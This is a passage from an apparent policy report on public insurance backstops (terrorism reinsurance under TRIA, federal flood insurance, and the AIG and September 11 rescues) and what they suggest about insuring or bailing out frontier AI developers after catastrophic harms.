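In 2003, the program's first full year, 27 percent of policies included terrorism cover, and by 2006 about 60 percent did. Later trends depend on the measure. The figures below, which the Federal Insurance Office collected from insurers, exclude workers' compensation because every such policy must cover terrorism.

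| Share with terrorism cover, measured by | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of policies | About 80% | 76% |
| Premiums | 63% | 56% |
| Property policy limits | 75% | 41% |
| Liability policy limits | 68% | 77% |

The property figure is the most worrying, because it gives more weight to expensive buildings. It fell from 51 percent to 41 percent between 2024 and 2025, while the liability figure rose from 59 percent to 77 percent. Swings that large in one year may partly reflect changes in how insurers report their policies. A Treasury advisory committee has also suggested that some of the apparent decline in cover comes from risk moving between types of insurer. Still, a business without terrorism cover would get nothing from TRIA, because the Treasury reimburses only insurers. People harmed by an AI system would have even less control over their protection, which would depend on whether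 the developer had bought insurance.

Terrorism cover is cheap for most businesses. When insurers charged for it between 2023 and 2025, it cost an average of 2.3 to 2.8 percent of the policy's total premium. Policies accounting for about 31 percent of premiums include it at no extra charge. Businesses at higher risk often buy separate terrorism policies, which cost $554 per $1 million of cover in 2025, compared with $27 for cover inside an ordinary policy.

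The insurance broker Aon told the Treasury that the program had cut the price of property terrorism cover by about 80 percent. TRIA probably reduced prices, since it gives insurers free reinsurance. But prices would also have fallen as years passed without another attack on the scale of September 11, and Aon's figure does not separate the two causes.

### Does the program crowd out private capital?

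A private reinsurer cannot easily compete with the Treasury for the losses that TRIA covers. Suppose a reinsurer promises to pay $1 billion after an attack that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. It needs at least $10 million a year to cover its expected losses, and more to pay for the capital it holds against the claim. The Treasury charges the insurer nothing for the same promise, and if it ever pays, the surcharge falls on customers throughout the industry. Insurers therefore have little reason to buy private reinsurance for the 80 percent that the government would pay.

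Federal coverage therefore almost certainly crowds out some private coverage within the federal layer. It is harder to tell whether private capital would replace the Treasury if it left, and whether the Treasury's presence makes private companies willing to cover more of the loss below the federal layer.

Private terrorism reinsurance has grown since the program began. Treasury studies put its capacity at $4 billion to $6 billion in 2005 and $6 billion to $8 billion in 2014. In 2023, insurers other than captives reported reinsurance limits of $76.6 billion for a single terrorism loss, and the Federal Insurance Office says later figures have been similar. The increase partly reflects different measures, because the earlier figures are estimates of market capacity and the later one adds up the limits individual insurers bought. Many reinsurers also cover terrorism within contracts written mainly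 for hurricanes and other natural disasters. Even with federal support, terrorism reinsurance has grown more slowly than reinsurance for natural disasters.

The best evidence that TRIA can shrink without driving insurers away is its 2015 renewal, which gradually cut the federal share from 85 to 80 percent and doubled the program trigger from $100 million to $200 million. The Treasury saw no disruption, so private insurers could evidently bear more than Congress had previously required. But these changes were small, and they do not show what would happen if Congress removed the federal layer completely.

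Insurers and their customers say private cover would shrink without TRIA. The Reinsurance Association of America, a trade group, told the Treasury that reinsurers commit their current capital because TRIA limits the largest losses. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies warned that much higher deductibles would force all but the largest insurers to risk their survival to offer terrorism cover. The Coalition to Insure Against Terrorism's *Business Coalition Submits Comments to Treasury on TRIA Effectiveness Review* (2026) gives the views of commercial insurance buyers, including real estate, banking and energy companies. In comments that the Treasury quotes, the coalition doubts that the private market alone would provide enough cover. All of these groups benefit from a federal promise that costs them nothing in advance, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.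 The Congressional Research Service, which has no such interest, says it is uncertain whether private cover would stay available and affordable without TRIA.

A small market operates without the backstop. In 2025, insurers earned about $212 million from separate terrorism policies that TRIA does not support, compared with $621 million from separate policies that it does support. The unsupported policies cost more on average, at $54,731 compared with $45,044. The Treasury cannot tell whether that is because they lack federal support or because they provide more cover. The existence of this market does not show that insurers could replace a program with a $100 billion cap.

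The strongest reason to doubt that the private market could fully replace TRIA is the shortage of cover for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks. Reinsurers offer much less cover for these than for conventional attacks, even though TRIA can cover both. This shortage seems to come more from the potential size of correlated losses than from government competition. The most extreme AI losses would probably be large and correlated too.

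### An untested promise

TRIA's record is good evidence that a backstop can coexist with a working insurance market for more than two decades. It shows that most businesses will buy cover if it is cheap, and that Congress can increase private companies' share of the risk over time. The Federal Insurance Office found no sign that the program discourages insurers from offering cover.

The absence of claims is weak evidence of how likely or expensive an attack might be. If an attack large enough to trigger payment had a 5 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of none in 24 years would still be about 29 percent. No one knows how quickly the Treasury would pay, or whether Congress would let it collect surcharges from businesses still recovering from an attack.

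The Treasury has no real claims to draw on, so it relies partly on models. In 2026, it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a combined physical and cyber attack on data centers in Ashburn, Virginia. Captives, larger American insurers and foreign insurers without American affiliates estimated total losses of $14.6 billion. The insurers would pay about $5.6 billion, their reinsurers $4.1 billion and the Treasury $4.8 billion. The Treasury would later have to recover 140 percent of its share. Property damage and worker injuries account for only about $1.6 billion of the losses, and most of the rest comes from disruption to the cloud services that the data centers support.

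The Ashburn model helps show how one failure could affect many insurers, but TRIA would pay in that scenario only because terrorists caused the damage. If a faulty AI system accidentally shut down the same data centers, insurers could face many of the same claims without federal help.

Another Treasury model simulated a ransomware worm spreading through a widely used operating system. It estimated insured losses of $3.3 billion in a once-in-a-century year and $49 billion in a once-in-a-thousand-years one. The larger figure is about 12 times the annual cyber premiums of the 61 insurers in the model. These results may overstate what insurers would owe, because the Treasury did not apply policy exclusions. They also depend heavily on assumptions about very rare events, as do the estimates of the nuclear subsidy.

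### The 2026 reauthorization

TRIA expires on 31 December 2027. On 29 June 2026, the House voted 373–15 to extend it for seven years, to 2034. Legal Newsline (2026) reports that the House bill would keep the minimum loss for certifying an attack at $5 million until 2029, then raise it to $10 million, and would make the certification process more open. The higher minimum would have little effect on federal spending, since the Treasury pays nothing until the year's insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million.

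The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The House and Senate bills agree on duration, but they differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). At the end of September, neither bill had become law, and the chambers still had to agree on a single text.

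Congress has more than a year before the program expires, but insurers will need to know sooner whether it will be extended, because a one-year policy sold in February 2027 would still be in force in early 2028, after the current program ends. When earlier renewals ran late, members of the Coalition to Insure Against Terrorism received policies with "springing exclusions", which would have cancelled their terrorism cover if TRIA lapsed. To keep such exclusions out of 2027 policies, Congress would have to enact the extension by about the end of 2026. The program did lapse at the end of 2014, and President Barack Obama signed its renewal 12 days later. That lapse was too short, and renewal too widely expected, to show how insurers would behave without a backstop.

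## Flood: the National Flood Insurance Program

The National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) insures American homes and businesses against floods. The government insures customers directly and sets the price, whereas private insurers sell the first layer of cover under the nuclear and terrorism schemes. For decades, the NFIP charged many customers less than their cover was likely to cost. It now owes the Treasury $22.5 billion, even though Congress cancelled $16 billion of its debt in 2017.

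### Federal cover in exchange for local building rules

By the 1950s, private insurers clearly could not cover floods profitably, according to *Flood Insurance* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Insurers knew too little about the risk to set accurate premiums, and floods could be catastrophic, so insurers would have had to charge more than many people could afford. Meanwhile, the government was spending more and more to repair flooded buildings.

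In 1968, Congress offered federal insurance to the residents of any community that agreed to control building where floods were likely. These communities must enforce rules on land use, building standards and new construction in "special flood hazard areas". In these areas, the chance of a flood is at least 1 percent a year, or about 26 percent over a 30-year mortgage. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the program, maps the areas and visits communities to check enforcement. By May 2023, 91 percent of the communities FEMA had identified were taking part.

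If a town refuses the rules, none of its residents can buy NFIP cover. This gives local politicians a reason to enforce rules that builders may dislike. Robert Gordon of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade group, told a Senate committee in 2025 that the private sector "could never replace" the program's role in flood maps, building codes and floodplain management. His testimony appears in the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026). It is fairly good evidence because private insurers would gain more from claiming they could replace the program.

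FEMA also gives premium discounts of 5 to 45 percent in communities that do more than the minimum. GAO found that only four of the 19 eligible activities reduce potential damage to properties the program already insures. The rest include publicity and flood warnings. Some, such as keeping new houses off open land, may prevent future losses, but other policyholders pay for the discounts now. An AI pool could make the same mistake if it cut premiums for safety measures without checking that they reduced expected losses.

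### Why premiums were too low

FEMA's old pricing method gave two kinds of discount. Owners paid a subsidized rate if their building was older than the area's first flood map. If a new map put a building in a riskier zone, its owner could keep the old zone's rate, which FEMA called grandfathering. Both discounts protected people who had not known about the danger when they built or bought.

The undiscounted rates were often wrong too. FEMA set them mainly by a building's zone on the flood map and its height relative to the expected flood, and used the same rates nationwide. It counted floods from rivers and the sea but not from heavy rain, and it ignored the value of the building. $250,000 of cover therefore cost the same for a $250,000 house as for a $5 million one, although a flood that destroyed the cheaper house would cause the same claim as one that did damage worth 5 percent of the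 expensive house's value.

GAO also found that the old rates did not reflect the risk of catastrophic floods. Insurers normally add a catastrophe loading, the part of a premium that pays for rare, very large losses. Suppose a flood program pays claims of $2 billion in 29 years out of 30 and $32 billion in the other. Its average cost is $3 billion a year. If it collects only $2 billion a year, it will break even for 29 years and then fall $30 billion short.

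In September 2021, FEMA believed that about 22 percent of its policies cost less than their risk justified. After adopting a better method, it put the share at 66 percent. In December 2022, the median policyholder paid $689 a year including fees, while the median full-risk price was $1,288.

### Borrowing from the Treasury

The program's finances looked sound for decades, until Hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Wilma struck in 2005. From 1980 to 2004, its debt never exceeded about $917 million and repeatedly returned to zero. The figures in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority* (2026).

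| Fiscal year | Main reason for borrowing | Borrowed | Debt at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Wilma | $16.6 billion | $16.9 billion |
| 2013 | Hurricane Sandy | $6.25 billion | $24 billion |
| 2017 | Flood losses and debt repayments | $7.4 billion | $30.4 billion |
| 2018 | Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria | $6.1 billion | $20.5 billion, after Congress cancelled $16 billion |
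| 2025 | Flood claims | $2 billion | $22.5 billion |

Congress raised the NFIP's borrowing limit when disasters made it too low, from $1.5 billion before Katrina to $20.8 billion by March 2006 and $30.4 billion after Sandy. The NFIP reached that limit in September 2017, and a month later Congress cancelled $16 billion of the program's debt so that it could pay hurricane claims.

Since 2005, the NFIP has repaid only $2.82 billion of what it borrowed, while paying $6.17 billion in interest. The Congressional Research Service puts yearly interest at about $619 million, roughly 13 percent of what policyholders now pay in. It cites an October 2023 FEMA announcement that predates the latest loan, so the current figure may be higher. GAO calculated that repaying the debt over 30 years, on top of the continuing shortfall in premiums, would take about $1.9 billion a year. To raise that, FEMA would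 have to charge a 60 percent surcharge on every policy in the first year, and some customers would leave, with fewer remaining to repay the debt. GAO thinks the program will probably never repay the debt on the present terms.

FEMA has also passed some risk to private reinsurers. In 2017, it bought $1.04 billion of reinsurance and claimed all of it after Hurricane Harvey, which cost the program more than $9 billion. Its 2025 reinsurance provided $758 million of cover and would have paid only for a storm that cost the program more than $7 billion. Private companies are therefore willing to take on a limited layer of a public insurer's losses, at least for a risk they can model.

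### Properties that flood again and again

FEMA can refuse to insure a building only if a state or community has declared that the building violates floodplain rules. A high risk of flooding is not grounds for refusal, so FEMA keeps covering properties that a private insurer would drop.

*Flood Risk Mitigation* (Cackley 2026), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, reports that properties with at least two losses had received 48 percent of all NFIP claim payments by December 2021. It also reports that about 2.5 percent of current policies cover "repetitive loss" properties not yet elevated, moved or otherwise protected. Combining these figures would be misleading because the 48 percent also includes claims on buildings that have since left the program or become safer. Still, a fairly small group of properties has clearly cost the program a great deal.

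FEMA can pay to remove or elevate a risky building, but it does so slowly. In data from 2008 to 2014, the average federal cost was $136,000 to buy and demolish a property and $107,000 to elevate one. Owners can refuse to sell, and a purchase usually takes at least two to three years. Between 1989 and 2025, FEMA protected 12,972 repetitive loss properties. The number still unprotected, including those without NFIP insurance, rose from about 131,000 in 2009 to 227,000 in 2026.

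Owners now pay more after repeated claims. Cackley gives the example of a South Carolina house with a $1,507 premium and one claim since April 2023. A second claim would add a $482 surcharge, and a third would raise the surcharge to $964. Even the higher surcharge would take more than 100 years to cover the cost of elevating an average house, so surcharges alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

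### Higher rates in 2012 and the retreat in 2014

After Katrina, the discounts were hard to defend as temporary relief for a few owners. In the Biggert-Waters Flood Insurance Reform Act of 2012, Congress ordered FEMA to phase out many of them. New buyers of older houses lost the subsidized rate immediately, and grandfathered rates were also due to end. The Act also created a reserve fund for future disasters, and FEMA finances the fund through an extra charge on policies.

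Homeowners protested the new prices, and less than two years later Congress passed the Homeowner Flood Insurance Affordability Act of 2014. The act restored discounts for house buyers, kept grandfathering, and limited yearly increases on most policies to 18 percent. Second homes, businesses and some repeatedly flooded properties still faced increases of 25 percent a year.

Congress funded the restored discounts through a yearly surcharge on all policyholders rather than through general taxation. The surcharge is $25 for a main home and $250 for any other property. Customers whose premiums already cover their full risk also pay it, so some policyholders subsidize others whose houses may be worth more than their own.

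### Risk Rating 2.0

FEMA introduced a new pricing method, Risk Rating 2.0, in October 2021 and had applied it to every policy by April 2023. The method uses several catastrophe models, computer programs that simulate many possible floods and estimate the damage from each. The total that the program should collect is the average yearly loss from these models plus expenses, the cost of reinsurance and a margin for the risk FEMA keeps. FEMA divides this total among policyholders according to each building's distance from water, elevation, construction and replacement cost.

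The models cover flooding from heavy rain, coastal erosion and tsunamis as well as from rivers and storm surges. FEMA adjusted their results after comparing them with the program's actual losses from 1992 to mid-2018. The new prices are still uncertain estimates of risk, but they are far better than the old ones. Prices fell for about 19 percent of policyholders, many of whom had cheaper houses and had been paying too much.

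FEMA applies price cuts immediately but must phase in increases because of the legal caps. In one of GAO's examples, an owner had been paying $1,017 for cover with a full price of $2,200, and the first increase could raise the premium only to $1,200. At 18 percent a year, a premium of *P* takes ln(*F*/*P*)/ln(1.18) years to reach a full price of *F*. That is 4.7 years here, so the owner would reach the full price at the fifth renewal, or later if the full price rose in the meantime.

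GAO estimated how long the whole program would take under different caps and how much revenue it would lose on the way.

| Yearly cap on increases | Time until 95 percent of policies pay the full price | Total premium shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Current caps (18 percent for most policies) | 15 years, to 2037 | $26.7 billion |
| 9 percent for all policies | 34 years | $69 billion |
| 25 percent for all policies | 11 years | $18 billion |

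The 9 percent cap comes from proposed legislation. These estimates assume that everyone still paying a discounted premium stays in the program, which is doubtful. The Associated Press' *Takeaways from the AP’s analysis on the fundamental flaws* puts the typical cost of a policy at $1,100, up roughly 90 percent in five years. It describes a Louisiana homeowner who dropped his policy after the price rose from about $900 to $4,000. The number of policies fell by about 500,000 over the same five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Millions facing flood risks lack coverage as federal insurance costs climb* (2026).

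Low prices had not produced wide coverage either. GAO's *Flood Insurance* (October 2026) found that 86 percent of high-risk properties had no NFIP policy, and that growth in private coverage had offset the program's decline since 2010. The larger problem seems to be the limited reach of the purchase requirement. Owners with federally backed mortgages must have flood insurance if their property is in a mapped hazard area, but about 13 million high-risk properties are outside those areas, partly because the maps don't account for heavy rain. About 43 percent of properties inside the areas have flood insurance, compared with 2 percent outside.

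The new prices have met strong political resistance. Ten states sued FEMA in June 2023, arguing in part that the method conflicts with the program's duty to offer reasonable rates. Representative Troy Carter of Louisiana accused FEMA of abandoning its mandate to provide affordable insurance, according to The Advocate's *Louisiana lawmakers pan GAO report on FEMA flood insurance pricing*. The five Gulf Coast states, including Louisiana, together have 61 percent of NFIP policies. They had some of the most underpriced cover, and the median price increases they needed were among the highest.

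Risk Rating 2.0 remains in place, and in May 2026 a council appointed to review FEMA recommended keeping it and helping selected homeowners with the cost. Since 2017, Congress has extended the program only for short periods. The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *National Flood Insurance Program Extended Through Dec. 11* (2026). The program lapsed for six weeks in late 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *What Happens If the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) Lapses?* explains that the program's borrowing limit falls to $1 billion during a lapse. A major hurricane at such a time could leave the program unable to pay claims promptly.

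### How an AI pool could repeat these mistakes

**Opening discounts are hard to withdraw.** The subsidy for older buildings made sense when few owners knew their flood risk, but some policyholders still had it 53 years later. Low opening prices in a new AI pool would also be easy to justify, since nobody knows the right premium and a high one might drive developers away. Once developers had planned around the low price, any increase would look to them like a new tax. Congress could write an end date for the discount into the original law, but it could also repeal that date, as it did with much of the 2012 reform. GAO recommends replacing flood discounts with aid for people who cannot afford the full price, paid openly from the federal budget. Congress had not done this by February 2026.

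**Policyholders lobby Congress over flood insurance premiums.** FEMA's actuaries calculate what each policy should cost, but Congress decides how quickly FEMA can charge that amount. Having an independent agency price AI cover would therefore provide only limited protection from such lobbying, because the agency would also need the power to collect the price it calculated.

**Borrowing authority hides underpricing.** GAO estimated that discounted flood premiums would cost the program $2.7 billion in 2023, but the federal budget does not record that cost. It becomes visible only when a disaster forces the NFIP to borrow. An AI pool's shortfall could go unnoticed for much longer. Suppose the pool has a 1 percent chance each year of a $100 billion loss. It should collect at least $1 billion a year, but it charges only $200 million. There is an 82 percent chance that it would go 20 years without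 a disaster and accumulate $4 billion, with no losses to show that its premiums were too low.

Even a correctly priced pool would have saved only $20 billion by that point, before interest, and would have to borrow heavily if the disaster came then. Debt after a catastrophe therefore does not prove that premiums were too low. A better test is to compare expected losses with the premiums collected each year, and GAO has urged FEMA to publish that comparison.

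A public pool can also end up with the worst risks. If the NFIP moved more policies to private insurers, they would probably take only the houses safe enough to insure profitably. An AI pool that charged every developer the same rate could lose the most careful ones to private insurers, although this matters less for losses too large for any private insurer to cover.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

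FEMA could check its models against more than 25 years of claims. AI has almost no record of large losses, so an agency could not calculate a full-risk premium with similar confidence, and a low premium would be easier to defend. When homeowners complain about a flood premium, FEMA can show how it estimated the risk to their house, but a regulator would find it much harder to prove that a frontier developer should pay $500 million instead of $50 million.

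The NFIP has about 4.5 million policies, many held by households that would struggle to pay more. An AI pool might have fewer than ten major payers, some with tens of billions of dollars. Their wealth weakens the argument for affordability discounts, and raising their premiums would anger fewer voters. But a small group of companies can organize more easily than millions of homeowners and can threaten to move investment abroad. Flood insurance provides little evidence about which effects would be stronger.

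Flood insurance usually covers the policyholder's own losses, so a homeowner who drops it mainly puts their own house at risk. An AI developer without insurance could leave thousands of other people uncompensated. The case for compulsory insurance is therefore stronger for AI than for floods, but the case for subsidies is weaker because they would go to the company that might cause the harm.

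## Rescues without a prior scheme: implicit government guarantees

Governments often pay for disasters that no law obliges them to cover. Congress voted money for airlines and bereaved families ten days after the September 11 attacks, and in 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed in a single evening to rescue the insurer AIG. A company has an implicit guarantee if others expect the government to rescue it. If frontier developers already have one, taxpayers may have to pay for extreme AI losses even when a legislature has declined to create a backstop.

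### Why a refusal is hard to believe

A government has good reason to announce that it will never rescue anyone, because companies will be more careful and buy more insurance if they believe the announcement. Most of that reason disappears after a disaster. Refusing aid cannot undo past carelessness, and it immediately leaves officials with unpaid victims and frightened lenders. A refusal might help prevent the next disaster, but that will probably happen under another government. Companies can predict this, so they have reason to doubt the announcement. Congress cannot easily solve the problem by banning rescues, because a majority that wants a rescue can repeal the ban.

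Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses the term "charity hazard" for companies taking less care because they expect the government to absorb part of their losses. It is a form of moral hazard, but no insurer has sold the company a policy, so none has charged it a premium or inspected its safety controls.

An implicit guarantee lets a company borrow more cheaply long before any rescue. If a company owes $100 billion and has a 2 percent chance each year of a failure in which its lenders would lose half their money, they need about $1 billion a year in extra interest to break even. If they expect the government to cover their losses in four failures out of five, they need only $200 million. The extra interest per dollar lent is roughly *p* × *L* × (1 − *g*), where *p* is the yearly chance of failure, *L* is the share of the loan lost without a rescue and *g* is the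 chance of a rescue if the company fails.

The expectation of a rescue also makes it cheaper for the company to act recklessly. If the company doubled its chance of failure to 4 percent, lenders who expected no rescue would charge it another $1 billion a year, while lenders who put the chance of a rescue at 80 percent would charge only another $200 million.

### Airlines and families after September 11

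President Bush signed the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act on 22 September 2001. The act offered airlines up to $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. The cash covered losses from the order that had grounded all flights and from lost business through the end of the year. Congress divided it largely by the size of each airline's operations, and airlines did not have to pay it back or give the government any stock.

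The loan guarantees had stricter terms than the cash grants. A new federal board could demand fees and warrants, which are rights to buy a company's stock at a fixed price. Borrowers also had to limit the pay of their highest earners for two years. The board approved fewer than half of the 16 applications and backed about $1.6 billion of loans. United Airlines went bankrupt in December 2002, days after the board rejected its application. By most accounts, the government earned more from the fees and warrants than it lost on defaults, but the cash grants were a pure cost to taxpayers.

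The Act also limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to the insurance they already had. In exchange, victims could claim from a new Victim Compensation Fund without proving fault. Congress put no limit on the fund's total spending. Claimants had to give up the right to sue the airlines, and about 97 percent of eligible families of those killed accepted these terms.

| | Deaths | Injuries |
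|---|---|---|
| Successful claims | 2,880 | 2,680 |
| Total paid | About $6 billion | About $1 billion |
| Average award | About $2.1 million | About $400,000 |
| Range of awards | $250,000 to $7.1 million | $500 to $8.6 million |

The awards for deaths varied so much because Congress told the fund's administrator, Kenneth Feinberg, to replace lost earnings. A stockbroker's family therefore received far more than a dishwasher's. He also had to subtract life insurance and pensions, so a family got less if the person who died had bought life insurance. Feinberg later argued that a future fund should pay every family the same amount.

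Taxpayers bore the whole cost of the fund. Some people who became ill from the dust waited years for compensation, because the fund stopped taking claims in December 2003 and Congress did not revive it until 2011. In February 2019, the fund was running out of money and cut pending awards by at least half. Congress restored them that summer.

### The rescue of AIG

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told reporters that day that he had never considered it appropriate to risk taxpayers' money on saving Lehman. The next evening, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion.

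AIG had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage securities. As the securities lost value and rating agencies downgraded AIG, the banks could demand cash that AIG did not have. Private banks tried to arrange a loan for AIG but failed. The first federal loan was too small, and the government revised the rescue three times in six months.

| Date | Government commitment | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
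| September 2008 | $85 billion credit line | Interest 8.5 percentage points above a market rate, and a 79.9 percent stake in AIG |
| October 2008 | Up to $37.8 billion more | Loans against AIG's bonds |
| November 2008 | About $152 billion in total, replacing both loans | Interest cut to 3 points above the market rate; the Treasury bought $40 billion of preferred stock |
| March 2009 | Up to $30 billion more, for a total of about $182 billion | More preferred stock |

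The banks whose securities AIG had insured did best from its rescue. A company financed mainly by the Federal Reserve bought the securities. Including the cash AIG had already handed over, the banks received almost the full face value of about $62 billion, although the securities were worth less than half of that. Goldman Sachs alone disclosed no loss on its dealings with AIG, and AIG later reported paying it $12.9 billion in the months after the rescue.

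AIG's shareholders lost most of their investment, and its chief executive lost his job. The government had less control over other employees. In March 2009, AIG paid $165 million in bonuses to staff of the division that had sold the protection, under contracts it had signed before the rescue.

By December 2012, the government had recovered about $205 billion, which was $22.7 billion more than its largest commitment and a better result than almost anyone had expected. The rescue still had a cost, because taxpayers took a risk that private lenders had refused and would have lost heavily if financial markets had not recovered.

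In 2010, Congress tried to prevent a repeat by limiting the Federal Reserve's emergency loans to programs open to many borrowers, which rules out lending to save a single failing company. Congress can still give money to any company it chooses. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it gave passenger airlines about $54 billion to keep paying their workers, far more than it had given them in 2001.

### Whether frontier AI would get the same treatment

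According to Trout, charity hazard can arise in frontier AI only if a disaster would be large enough to force an emergency response and the government considers the industry too important to let fail. Trout thinks AI meets the first condition until researchers can rule out catastrophes such as a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon or AI agents disabling critical infrastructure.

Evidence that cyber losses could be large has grown since then. Trout and colleagues report that in April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic first gave it to operators of critical infrastructure so they could repair their systems. The model's abilities show that an AI-assisted attack could be very damaging, but they don't show how likely one is.

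Importance is harder to judge, because an industry can be essential even if none of its companies is. The scale of investment supports the case that the AI industry is essential. Trout and colleagues put technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure at about $400 billion a year, and plans for 2026 were higher. They also say that the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the Federal Reserve have all identified the boom as a possible risk to growth. A government that feared a recession might support AI companies even if it blamed them for the disaster.

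David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued the opposite in November 2025. In a post quoted by ITPro, he wrote that the United States had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. Semafor's *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout* similarly argues that no technology company is too big to fail, and that OpenAI would disappear like many earlier startups if customers stopped paying.

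Sacks's argument probably holds for a company that fails because its products are worse than its rivals', but it is weaker after a catastrophe. Three providers account for most deployments of foundation models, so if one failed, its customers could overwhelm the others. Regulators might also suspend similar models everywhere. Unpaid bills could spread the failure to suppliers and their lenders. OpenAI planned about $1.4 trillion of computing commitments over eight years, according to CiOL (2025), and the companies building that capacity have lenders to repay.

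The government's use of AI for national security provides evidence both for and against an implicit guarantee for AI companies. In early 2026, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" after the company sought guarantees that the military would not use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon hours later, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026). The Pentagon evidently wanted frontier AI but was willing to punish one of the leading suppliers. A rescue might therefore depend partly on which company needed it and on that company's relations with the administration.

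Evidence from past industrial disasters is mixed. Trout looked briefly at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found that the government showed the companies responsible little charity, although they relied on public emergency services and repaid the cost later. But BP could afford to pay, and an AI developer that had spent its money on data centers might not be able to.

Trout also argues that a public backlash makes a bailout less likely, since a government that is shutting an industry down has less reason to support it. After the Fukushima accident, however, Japan both kept nearly all its reactors closed for years and put 1 trillion yen into the plant's owner, TEPCO, taking control of the company so that it could keep operating and compensating victims. An AI developer could likewise lose permission to release new models and still receive public money.

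On balance, frontier AI as an industry seems to meet Trout's conditions, but the case that any single company meets them is much weaker. Lenders to one developer should therefore see a rescue as possible but not certain.

### What OpenAI said in November 2025

OpenAI's executives discussed a federal role in two interviews that became public on 5 November 2025. They were talking about different things, but much of the reaction conflated them.

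In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the government would end up insuring AI companies, as Cowen said it did nuclear plants. (It no longer does so for large reactors.) Altman replied that when something becomes big enough, "the federal government is kind of the insurer of last resort", and gave financial crises as an example. He expected this to apply to AI, but added, "I don't want them writing our insurance policies."

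At a Wall Street Journal event, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said a government guarantee could "really drop the cost of the financing" and let the company borrow more against each dollar of its own money. According to Tom's Hardware, the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, and she answered, "Exactly." Within hours, she wrote on LinkedIn that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", which was that government and industry both had to help build industrial capacity.

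Altman wrote in a longer clarification the next day that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers and had discussed loan guarantees only for American chip factories. He added, in a passage quoted by CiOL, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail." He still accepted a government role in catastrophes such as a huge AI-driven cyberattack.

Sacks responded on X, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* reports that he offered easier permits and power generation instead. Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reports that unnamed officials also said the administration was not considering a financial backstop.

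Senator Elizabeth Warren was not reassured. In a letter to the White House published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she wrote that in March OpenAI had asked the administration for "[t]ax credits, loans, and other vehicles", and in October for loan guarantees or grants that could support commercial data centers. Her account is difficult to reconcile with Altman's, unless the October request concerned only the factories that supply the data centers. Warren suspected OpenAI of entangling itself with the economy so that the government would have to save it. She had much less evidence of such a plan than of OpenAI's desire for public support.

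### Guaranteeing loans is different from compensating victims

A loan guarantee protects lenders, and it can cost taxpayers billions even if AI never harms anyone. If a developer borrows $10 billion for data centers and cannot repay it because it has too few customers, the government pays the bank. Compensation for harm, by contrast, goes to people who never chose to do business with the developer. Altman was therefore consistent in rejecting guarantees for OpenAI's data centers while expecting the government to help after a catastrophe.

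Confusing protection for lenders with compensation for victims could leave victims worse off. A developer might have $20 billion of assets and owe $40 billion to lenders and $40 billion to people its model has harmed. If the claims rank equally in bankruptcy, each group gets $10 billion. A government guarantee of the loans would pay the lenders another $30 billion and the victims nothing more. But lenders often have first claim on a company's buildings and equipment, so the victims might get less than $10 billion.

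The guarantee would also remove lenders' reason to ask about safety. The Decoder (2025) notes that loans or guarantees open to the whole sector would still shift financial risk to the public, and a dominant company like OpenAI would probably benefit most.

### A written scheme or an improvised rescue

An improvised rescue can be fast if an agency already has money and the legal power to spend it. The Federal Reserve saved AIG's creditors in a day. The families of people killed on September 11 waited longer because Congress had to create a fund, and the fund's administrator had to write rules and value each claim. Schemes set up in advance can also pay quickly, as after Three Mile Island, but reactor owners could take years to pay for a much larger accident.

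A legislature is more likely to treat victims equally if it sets the rules before anyone knows who the victims will be. Congress created a compensation fund after the September 11 attacks, but families bereaved by the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, also a terrorist attack, received no comparable federal fund. Similarly, an AI disaster that hit Manhattan might lead to a more generous fund than one that did the same damage over several years in small towns.

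A scheme set up in advance can charge for its guarantee, although none of the nuclear, terrorism and flood programs has consistently charged according to risk. AIG paid the government nothing for protection while it was taking the risks. It began paying only after it had failed, at a rate that was high at first.

The strongest advantage of a written scheme is that the government can set conditions before a disaster. When the US government rescued AIG in 2008, it could dismiss the chief executive, but it was too late to make the company hold more cash before the crisis. Trout and colleagues argue that a government that commits early to covering extreme losses could ask AI developers for security measures, disclosure and premiums in return.

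Conditions invented in a crisis are also easier to challenge. An AIG shareholder sued over the government's 79.9 percent stake, and in 2015 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no power to demand it. He awarded no damages, because the shares would have been worthless without the loan. An appeals court overturned the ruling two years later, finding that the shareholder had no right to bring the claim.

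### When a promise adds to the expectation of rescue

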